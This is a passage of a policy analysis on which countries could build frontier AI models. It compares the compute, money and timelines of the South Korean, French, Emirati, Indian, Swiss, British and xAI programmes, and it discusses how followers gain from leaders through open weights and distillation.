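These figures count models rather than countries, and one company can release many models. Most of the growth occurs because the threshold stays fixed while training runs get larger. In the median scenario the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in five years, so by 2030 a run of 10^26 operations is average for a notable model. Only 11 models that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The fixed threshold still matters for newcomers. Epoch AI expects the computing power a dollar buys to rise about 1.3-fold a year, and if rental prices fall accordingly, a run that costs $140 million to $210 million now would cost $65 million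 to $95 million at the start of 2030. More countries would then be able to train a model of a size that was exceptional in 2025.

Epoch AI also did not model two things that bear on regulation: better algorithms and the effect of regulation itself on the number of large models.

It lists a forecast of the number of developers as future work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a rough forecast. It argues that, on 2025 cost trends, universities, start-ups and almost all companies already could not afford frontier training. The exceptions were Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the AI companies in computing partnerships with them, and their Chinese equivalents. The list was already incomplete in 2025 because it omits xAI, but adding xAI leaves the number of countries at two.

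### Could middle powers pool what they have?

The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would add one frontier programme if it succeeded. Its members would share the programme, and none of them could continue it alone if the partnership broke up.

The G7 countries other than the United States together probably have enough chips for a single run. At the rate assumed in the previous section, their 79,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 operations in a little over five weeks, and a third of those chips could do it in under four months. The real total is probably higher, because Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone is larger than the figure Abecassis and colleagues give for the whole United States a year earlier, and growth is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

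Getting those chips into one project would be much harder. They belong to many owners, and the public ones already have users. The French partition in the CNAS index, for example, is open to academic and industrial researchers through a national allocation system, and a planned Spanish site is supposed to offer free services to companies. A government would have to take chips away from these users to give them to a frontier project. The sites are also far apart. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership could link data centres in several countries for some of the work, but concede that concentrated compute performs better. The five large European sites would help if they open on schedule in 2027.

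Money is also a constraint, even for a group of countries. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, which would buy about one leading cluster in 2028, but it plans to spread the money over many sites. Abecassis and colleagues also project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this may be too high, and the memo includes a warning from Epoch AI that the underlying figures are unreliable.

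The case for pooling people relies on the 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers who have ties to other countries. Abecassis and colleagues compiled the names in October 2025 by looking up the most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and citations build up over decades. Frontier companies now publish little about their methods, so many of the people who know how to train a 2026 model may be far down the list or missing from it. The memo also doesn't list how many of the 87 already work outside the United States and China, so readers can't tell how many would have to move.

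So far, though, Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that the EU joined only in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed it, and that joining an American framework remains the default because middle powers have not built their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that the United States should lead the pooling. An American-led partnership might well produce frontier models, but it probably wouldn't offer a way to escape American rules.

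A group of middle powers could probably train one respectable large model by 2028 if its governments made this a priority. A lasting frontier programme looks unlikely before 2030 unless the governments are frightened into starting one, most obviously by an American decision to cut off access to models. If the United States also cut off chips, though, the group would lose the hardware it needs to respond.

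### The forty countries that could build a bomb

Researchers who study nuclear weapons use the term "latent capacity" for having the means to build a technology quickly without having built it. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave a famous but bad count of the countries with this capacity, saying that by some estimates 40 or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He said that if these countries had "the required fissile material", meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the world would be relying on their good intentions.

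In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), the political scientist Scott Sagan shows how others changed ElBaradei's remark when they repeated it. The Austrian government replaced "know-how" with "technical capability". In 2005 Greenpeace announced, citing ElBaradei, that 35 to 40 countries had "the capability of building atomic weapons in several months". This version omitted his condition and added a timetable he never gave.

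Academic counts had a similar flaw. One found 34 countries with a latent capability to build nuclear weapons in 1982, and an update found 48 in 1992. Both used substitutes for expertise because it could not be measured directly. A country that had run a research reactor for three years was counted as having nuclear engineers, and one that assembled cars and made radios or televisions was counted as having specialists in explosives and electronics. The update also assumed that anyone could buy uranium. A later dataset built along the same lines rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later.

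Counts that start from fissile material are much smaller. Sagan describes a 1977 study in which Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues judged that nine countries without nuclear weapons could build one within a year, fifteen more would need about four years, and the rest would need at least six. Of the nine, only South Africa went on to build any. Pakistan, one of the fifteen, also built them, and most analysts assume that Israel, another of the fifteen, has them. North Korea, which built them too, was in the group judged to need at least six years.

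Most countries that explored nuclear weapons never built them. Levite and Dalton write in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026) that some thirty states did so between the 1950s and the 1980s. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, and Levite and Dalton count Israel as a presumed fifth. Many states stopped by choice, but the technology was also hard. A 2005 survey that Sagan reproduces found that 18 countries had taken an interest in enriching uranium with centrifuges. Seven of them reached production, after an average of 14 years.

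Sagan's criticism also applies to AI. Researchers, national strategies and small language models are easy to count, like research reactors and car factories. Large supplies of advanced chips are scarce, like fissile material, and a count that ignores them will be too high. The CNAS index includes 67 countries, a figure that could easily be misread as the number about to build frontier AI.

He also separates two questions that people confuse: whether a country could build a nuclear weapon without outside help, and how quickly it could build one from its current position. No country has built a nuclear weapon without help from others, and none can make frontier AI entirely by itself. But with imported chips, a few countries might need only a few years, so an estimate is of little use unless it states which imports it assumes.

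The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. A country without an AI programme can download a finished open-weight model, but it has no similar way to get a nuclear weapon. A language model from 2023 is far behind the current frontier, while a nuclear weapon of 1945 design would still destroy a city. Chips, unlike plutonium, are ordinary commercial goods that companies sell and rent in huge numbers.

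The nuclear record of restraint is an equally poor guide. Many governments decided that they were safer without the bomb, and a treaty with inspections helped to keep them to that decision. AI has no such treaty, and governments expect to profit from the technology. They launched 41 new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026. A shortage of chips, money and experience keeps most of them from the frontier, and it could ease in a way that a settled preference for restraint would not.

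Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply the nuclear idea to a more modest goal, which is for Europe to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to foreign ones. A country would qualify for their coalition if it had a national open-source laboratory, a strong AI company or something equivalent. This is a much lower standard than a frontier programme, and they chose it because they think competing at the frontier is unrealistic for Europe. More countries could meet it than appear on Microsoft's list, though Ward-Jackson and McBride don't say how many.

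### What experts expect

Surveys that ask experts how many countries could build advanced AI are hard to find. The closest is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 per cent expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens.

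That makes the answers sound more exact than they were. Respondents moved a slider between 0 (two or three actors) and 100 (dozens), and the percentages appear to show which half of the scale they chose. Someone who picked 55 would count as expecting dozens, although only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60. An "actor" could also mean either a company or a government. The low end of the scale matches today's field almost exactly if actors are countries, but it is narrower than today's field if they are companies, because there are already more than three. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the question meant.

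Brandt and Segal recruited through the Council's members and partner institutes and do not claim that their sample represents experts in general. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America, and 39 per cent rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

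## How fast late starters have moved

Several countries have tried to build advanced models since 2023, and their results help test the capacity claim. The best common measure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages a model's results on a set of tests. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the version introduced in January 2026 used ten tests and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 51. Artificial Analysis changes the tests from time to time, so scores are best compared with others from the same month.

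### South Korea's contest

South Korea's attempt to catch up is the best documented. In June 2025 its government launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that Korean organisations could adapt and run without a foreign supplier. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the target was at least 95 per cent of the leading global models' performance. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the government chose the five led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The government planned to test them roughly every six months, eliminate the weakest and give their resources to the others.

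The Korean government's contribution was small by American standards. In *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put its total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented chips equivalent to about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, most of which went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, but only Upstage accepted.

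All five teams showed a model on 30 December 2025, less than five months after their selection (The Korea Times, 2025). That is fast, but few of the teams were beginners. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had trained language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

In January 2026 the government cut two teams instead of the planned one, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI had come last, and Naver's model used image and sound components from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Kan and colleagues say that the rules on foreign components had been unclear. After teams had submitted their models, the government decided that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every part themselves. Motif Technologies, a start-up that had existed for about a year and has fewer than 30 staff, won the spare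 place in a second competition.

Motif then produced the best model of the second round, Motif 3. It scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage's entry at 37, SK Telecom's at 35 and LG's at 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry called it the best model from any country outside the United States and China, but still eliminated it. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, quotes the vice minister as saying that Motif did less well on usability. Some critics had suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, as An (2026) reports in *120 Billion Won of GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams*. The score is probably genuine,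 but people who used the models were less impressed than it would suggest.

Even Motif was a long way from the target. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists three American models at 61 to 63 in the same month and says that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the target. Ninety-five per cent of the best score is nearly 60, so the ministry may have used a slightly easier comparison. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, but Willison notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 scored 52 that August with only 27 billion.

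Whether the gap is closing depends on which Korean models are compared. The ministry said in August that it had narrowed since the first round. In January LG's model scored 32 when the leader had 51, or 63 per cent of the leading score. Motif's 47 is 75 per cent of the later leading score of 63, a clear improvement, but Motif was not in the first round. The best second-round entry from an original team reached only 59 per cent. *AAII: South Korea Ranks a Solid Third in AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that a separate Upstage model, Solar Pro 4, scored 42. That is 67 per cent of the leading score, which does not suggest rapid catching up.

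The scores also give a rough estimate of the lag. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 51, and the best Korean model still scored lower in August 2026. If the tests stayed comparable, Korea was more than eight months behind. Microsoft estimated the lag at 5.9 months in 2025, but it used a different method, so the two figures aren't good evidence that the lag grew.

### What the Korean models cost

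The Korean developers' unusually good technical reports make it possible to work out how little they spent on training. SK Telecom says in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) that it planned its second-round model around 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. An quotes an official who valued the next round's support, about 1,000 chips for six months, at 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) a team, which is a little under $7 per chip-hour. At this price, SK Telecom's main run cost about $6 million. Upstage's model card, *Solar Open2 250B*, lists 2 million chip-hours for its entry, which would cost about $14 million.

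A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time, and SK Telecom trained it on about 8.5 trillion tokens. By the same six-operations rule as for its predecessor, A.X K1, training took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, a sixtieth of 10^26. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) reports 13.2 billion active parameters and 12.5 trillion tokens for the model of the same name, which gives about 10^24 operations. Under the lag formula, a country using a hundredth of the frontier's training compute would be two years behind, but Motif appears to be closer to the frontier than that.

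One reason for this speed is that the firms got much of their material free from abroad. About 70 per cent of Motif's training text came from collections that Nvidia has published. SK Telecom drew on the same collections for much of its English text and used stronger open models to generate some of its practice data. Both firms trained their own parameters "from scratch", as the contest required, but they did so with foreign help.

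GPUs were the main limit. SK Telecom had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens of usable text, far more than it could train on in the time available, so it selected the most useful part. According to Kim, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that the government had chosen a contest because the country had so few GPUs. The support has since risen from about 768 GPUs to about 1,000.

### Korea's second attempt

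The government has now concluded that the contest can't reach its original goal. It plans a separate frontier programme from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), about 3.9 trillion won will provide 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest will buy training data. Companies that join must match the state's money. The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, a lower target than the American frontier.

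If each new chip were only as fast as a B200, and the project used them as efficiently as SK Telecom planned to, 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven months. The real chips are faster, so the run should take less time. The price works out at about $290,000 a chip, several times what a large American cluster costs per chip, so it presumably also covers buildings or years of operation.

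Korea's tenfold budget increase would only double its budget relative to the frontier, because the cost of a frontier run should have grown about fivefold between June 2025 and March 2027, at a rate of 2.5-fold a year. That doubling is worth between three and four months of lag. The new programme may gain more by putting its chips into one project instead of dividing them among rival teams. The companies in the contest told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require a single project.

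The contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who points out that the contest was originally an attempt to build a frontier model too, but that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The opposition politician Han Dong-hoon was more critical, writing that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, so a competent plan would have allowed for it. He is right about that, because the target was always 95 per cent of whatever the leaders had achieved by the time of the test, and the budget did not grow as fast as theirs.

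### Mistral and the Emirates

France's case is the longest-running. Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Eight months later the company released Mixtral, an open-weight model that roughly matched GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had put into ChatGPT about a year earlier. By February 2024 Mistral had a model that it ranked second to GPT-4 among those available to customers. The founders already knew how to train language models, which a ministry would have needed years to learn.

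Mistral has not closed the remaining gap since then. It had raised about €2.8 billion by September 2025, and in December it released Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. By August 2026, the two highest-scoring developers outside the United States and China were both Korean, with scores of 47 and 42. Mistral's best model therefore scored at most 42, while the leader scored 63.

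Other countries have also become less keen to build on Mistral's models. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, describes the company as the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the two leading countries. But he finds that none of the sovereign model projects announced between February and December 2025 were based on Mistral's models, while Qwen gained one new project a quarter. Mistral's main limit is probably capital. It raised €2.8 billion over two and a half years, which is a lot for a European start-up but less than Anthropic spent on training in 2025 alone.

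The United Arab Emirates has had plenty of capital, but its record is less impressive than Mistral's. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 rented A100 chips. Its developers placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would mean a lag of six to ten months. By the six-operations rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, more than twice what A.X K2 took nearly three years later. When Falcon was released, the Emirates was arguably closer to the frontier than any other middle power.

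The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller, and the United Arab Emirates' best-known release of 2025, K2-Think, was an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which made K2-Think with the technology group G42, then trained its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, in December 2025. In August 2026 no Emirati model scored above 42 on the index either. The country clearly had enough money. It was more likely held back by a shortage of people who have trained frontier models and by the need for American licences to import the best chips, though nobody has measured how much each mattered.

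Some governments and companies have bought or adapted a model. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, reports that the Chinese company MiniMax built the Arabic model that Saudi Arabia's Humain presented in September 2026. Votee AI in Hong Kong says it trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. These are quick ways to get a useful product, but they are little evidence of whether Saudi Arabia or Hong Kong could build a model like Kimi K3.

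### India, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

India began by paying for access to chips. In April 2025 its government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and allotted it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Ten months after its selection, in February 2026, Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. That was fast, but Sarvam compared the larger model with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was by then 13 months old. At the same event BharatGen, a government-funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2, which has 17 billion parameters. Both groups put much of their effort into India's languages, which foreign developers serve poorly, and Param2 is too small to be an attempt at a frontier model.

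Switzerland shows that chips alone don't produce a near-frontier model. Its two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre started the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023, with more than 20 million francs and time on the Alps supercomputer. In September 2025 they released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, six times as many as Motif 3, but Apertus was only roughly level with Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024, which were behind the frontier when they were released.

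Part of the gap between Apertus and Motif 3 exists because Motif trained almost a year later and could use newer methods. The rest comes largely from the Swiss team's goals. They published their data and code, left out text whose owners had objected to its use, and did much less of the reinforcement learning that has produced most of the recent gains. Those were reasonable choices for a public research project, but a government that wanted the strongest possible model would choose differently, so Apertus is weak evidence of how fast Switzerland could move in an emergency.

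The United Kingdom has chips and experienced researchers but no national model yet. In June 2026 the London start-up Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls the country's first sovereign frontier model. Cosine said it would train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies signed memoranda to help shape the model. The memoranda are not orders, and they are better evidence of demand than of what the model will be able to do. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, pledged £400 million for sovereign computing at the same time.

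In November the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a roadmap with a target of late 2027 for a first national model. The institute advised the country not to try to match the United States and China. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened fully in July 2025, so even if the plan stays on schedule, the model will arrive more than two years later. Isambard-AI's chips are older than the B200s that SK Telecom used, but it has about ten times as many. Britain lacks a funded team entitled to use the machine, which already has academic users.

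A team with that claim can work quickly. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that Soofi S, a German model, was trained on up to 512 B200s in Munich between 24 March and 13 May 2026. The data centre had opened only in February. The run used about 253,000 chip-hours, which would cost less than $2 million at the Korean price.

### xAI as an upper bound on speed

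xAI is the best example of how fast a newcomer with almost no constraints can reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and other leading laboratories. It released its first model, Grok-1, that November. In xAI's own tests, Grok-1 did better than GPT-3.5 but fell well short of GPT-4. Mixtral, released a month later, performed at a similar level to Grok-1.

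xAI spent far more than Mistral could. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December. In Memphis it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and immediately ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. In July 2025 Grok 4 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. xAI therefore caught up 23 or 28 months after its founding, depending on which model one counts.

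No middle power has had xAI's combination of money, researchers, chips and quick access to electricity. Korea's whole frontier programme, at $3.5 billion before any private matching, is less than a third of what xAI raised in 2024, and frontier costs have grown several-fold since then. France has the researchers but has given them far less money than xAI raised. The United Arab Emirates has the money but needs the US government's permission to buy chips, whereas an American company could order as many as Nvidia would sell. xAI also got electricity quickly by bringing in gas turbines before the local grid could supply the site, which a government would struggle to do under its own planning rules.

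xAI's record is also a best case because xAI succeeded. Meta had more chips than almost anyone and still fell behind. xAI's lead was also brief. The leading models that Money Today lists for August 2026 are all from Anthropic and OpenAI. A country that started from scratch in early 2027 and matched xAI's timetable would reach the frontier in early to mid-2029, but might not stay there.

### The programmes compared

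The table gives index scores where a comparable score exists and a rough lag where none does. "bn" means billions of parameters. All the models listed were trained from scratch.

| Programme | Start | Money and chips | Best or largest model | Distance from the frontier at release | Distance in August 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | June 2025 | About $350m from the state; 768, later 1,000 B200s per team | Motif 3, July 2026, 314bn | 47 against 63 | 47 against 63 | Chips |
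| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | About €2.8bn by September 2025; 3,000 H200s for its largest model | Mistral Large 3, December 2025, 675bn | About 7 months (Microsoft's 2025 figure for France) | At most 42 against 63 | Capital |
| United Arab Emirates | 2023 (first Falcon models) | State funds; up to 4,096 A100s | Falcon 180B, September 2023, 180bn | 6 to 10 months | At most 42 against 63 | Experienced staff and chip licences |
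| India | April 2025 (Sarvam) | Subsidised use of 4,096 H100s | Sarvam 105B, February 2026, 105bn; Param2, 17bn | Over a year, by Sarvam's own comparison | At most 42 against 63 | Chips and money |
| Switzerland | December 2023 | Over 20m francs; part of the Alps supercomputer | Apertus, September 2025, 70bn | Over a year | At most 42 against 63 | Data rules and limited later-stage training |
| United Kingdom | June 2026 (Lumen Sovereign) | £400m pledged for computing; 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI | None yet; national model planned for late 2027 | No model | No model | A funded team |
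| xAI (United States) | March 2023 | Over $12bn by the end of 2024; 100,000, then 200,000 chips | Grok 3, February 2025; Grok 4, July 2025 | Level | Behind the leaders | None of the above |

A team that already knows how to train a model and has a few hundred to a few thousand modern chips takes five to ten months to build a competent one. Korea's first-round teams, Mistral, Sarvam and xAI, with Grok-1, all fall in that range. Apertus, a slower public project, took 21 months. The training run itself can take as little as seven weeks and cost a few million dollars, so teams spend most of their time assembling people and data and getting access to machines.

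Building a near-frontier model takes about two years under the best conditions anyone has had. Everyone else in the table has taken longer or stopped trying, and Mistral has been working for more than three and a half years. Motif is the most encouraging example for a newcomer. Its team of fewer than 30 people reached three-quarters of the leading score about 17 months after the company was founded. But closing the remaining gap will probably cost the most, and Motif no longer has the state's chips.

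After their first models, late starters have mostly not narrowed the gap with the leaders. The Emirates had a large model within a year of the leaders in 2023 and then fell back. Mistral was probably closest to the frontier in 2024. Korea gained ground in 2026, thanks to one new firm. The overall pattern is roughly what the lag formula gives for a flat budget, and it means that a follower's first model is a poor guide to its second. A government can produce one surprisingly strong model by concentrating its chips and its best people on a single training run, but so far only American and Chinese developers have produced strong models year after year.

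This record supports a weak version of the capacity claim. Half a dozen middle powers can produce a useful general model within a year of deciding to, and Korea could plausibly have one near today's frontier by the end of 2028 if its new programme gets its chips on time. The only example supporting the stronger version, that many countries could match the leaders in a few years, is a private American company with $12 billion. All these programmes were trying to catch leaders that kept improving and that published or sold much of what the followers used. A halt by the leaders would have changed both conditions.

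## What followers gain from leaders, and what happens if a leader stops

A follower makes some of its progress through its own research and gets the rest from the leader. The proportions matter most if the leader stops. A follower that does most of its own research would soon catch up and continue at much the same speed. One that mostly copies could also catch up, but its progress would then slow because it would have nobody left to copy.

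### How progress reaches followers

A published paper can save its readers the experiments that led to it. Followers now learn less this way, as American companies have become more secretive. Leaders also use research from followers. According to *America First*, an essay from July 2026 on whether the United States could slow AI by itself, Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that have become central to American models.

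Open weights give followers a finished model, which is far more useful than a description of one. Followers can also use it to write training data for their own model, as SK Telecom did. They don't gain the skill to build the next model, and they need hardware to run this one. Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The best open models are now Chinese, so middle powers would still have access to them if American AI development halted, at least at first.

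Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed channel. The follower sends the stronger model many tasks, keeps the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model can then learn from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a former ByteDance researcher who says that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. The paper adds that these laboratories still need a minimum amount of compute to distil well. A country without chips or a decent model to start from would gain little from distillation.

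Companies also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. The Trump administration defends this practice as part of open innovation while accusing Chinese companies of distilling models covertly, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Followers can also use the leader's models as research assistants. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories do this to speed up their own AI research. This would be difficult to prevent, because a request to fix a training program looks much the same whoever sends it. If a leader stopped improving its models but kept selling them, followers could still use them for research.

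Researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Mistral and xAI both progressed quickly at first this way. This knowledge normally goes out of date as the leader improves. If the leader stopped, it would stay useful for longer, and the leader's researchers might have more reason to leave. Nobody has measured how much of any follower's progress comes from the people it hires.

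Some of a leader's advantages hardly spread to followers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which competitors can't download.

### How far behind the followers are

The three-month lag that Raschka found in December depends on when he measured it. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days by 3 December, because nobody had released a better open model.

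Moonshot itself was a little closer than this suggests, because it had sold access to the model for 12 days before publishing the weights. But the leaders may have been further ahead, because they could have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December. Amazon faces no export controls at home, so access to American chips is evidently not enough to keep a developer within three months of the frontier.

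The gap looks wider on tests that are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and may also train it on a stronger model's answers to similar questions. A follower's lag on private tests is therefore probably a better guide to how its model will do on unfamiliar work.

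Cybersecurity is another area with a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models on an index compiled by Epoch AI. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model did about as well on three simulated networks as an American model from June, a lag of around five months. Part of that gap may be deliberate, as Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says that the developer, Moonshot, measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

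| Area | Lag of open-weight models | Model or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka |
| General ability | 6 months | Amazon Ergo | Raschka |
| General ability | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 | Barry |
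| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 | AISI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | 9 benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 8 benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* |

A fair summary is three to seven months, depending on the task, behind leaders that kept moving and kept selling access to their models.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from American models

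On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had a platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and that it had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (Quartz, 2026).

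The two accusations have different implications for a halt by American developers. If Moonshot copied Fable's answers, its progress depended on Anthropic's. If it had more chips than the rules allowed, K3's strength came partly from Moonshot's own research using better hardware, which it would keep after a halt.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly objected that the government had shown no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just come first on one of Arena's coding leaderboards, ahead of Fable 5. That result is hard to explain by copying alone, but it doesn't rule out copying,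 since a developer can add borrowed skills to its own.

An earlier sign that Moonshot's training data included Claude's outputs came in January, when Kimi K2.5 would sometimes refer to itself as Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The public web also contains many of Claude's answers, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot collected them on purpose, and it doesn't show how many were in the data. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of using thousands of unauthorised accounts to copy its models' reasoning.

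Moonshot credits K3's improvement to its own work on architecture and training, according to *Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models: Did Kimi K3.1 Pro Save Face?* (She Zongming, 2026). The company's examples include a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. Moonshot can't have learned these from Claude's answers, which don't reveal how Claude works inside. But the two sides are mostly talking about different stages of training. A better architecture makes pretraining more efficient, while distillation helps most in the later stage, so Moonshot could have done both.

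The following months were a rough natural experiment. American companies and security agencies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models while American developers released a series of flagships. Some commentators took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Then Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in late October and cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. She Zongming calls this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

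K3.1 Pro is a good counterexample to the claim that followers rely entirely on leaders. It is weaker evidence about how much they rely on them, because Maier describes it as K3's base model with substantially more reinforcement learning. It may have inherited whatever K3 had learned from Claude, and Moonshot could also have used Claude outputs it collected before the defences improved. The three months without a new flagship model were weak evidence too, since a gap that long is not unusual for one company.

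There is no reliable figure for the American share of K3. *America First* mentions a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech, but its author doesn't know how confident Leech would be in it. Anthropic's May 2026 paper forecasts that the United States could have a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. The forecast combines them, so it doesn't show how much of that lead would come from stopping distillation alone.

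### A model of catching up with a halted leader

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026), explains how a lag differs from catch-up time. In his model, the follower's own research adds an amount a each month, and diffusion, meaning everything that reaches it from the leader, closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G. The follower therefore moves at a + δG per month.

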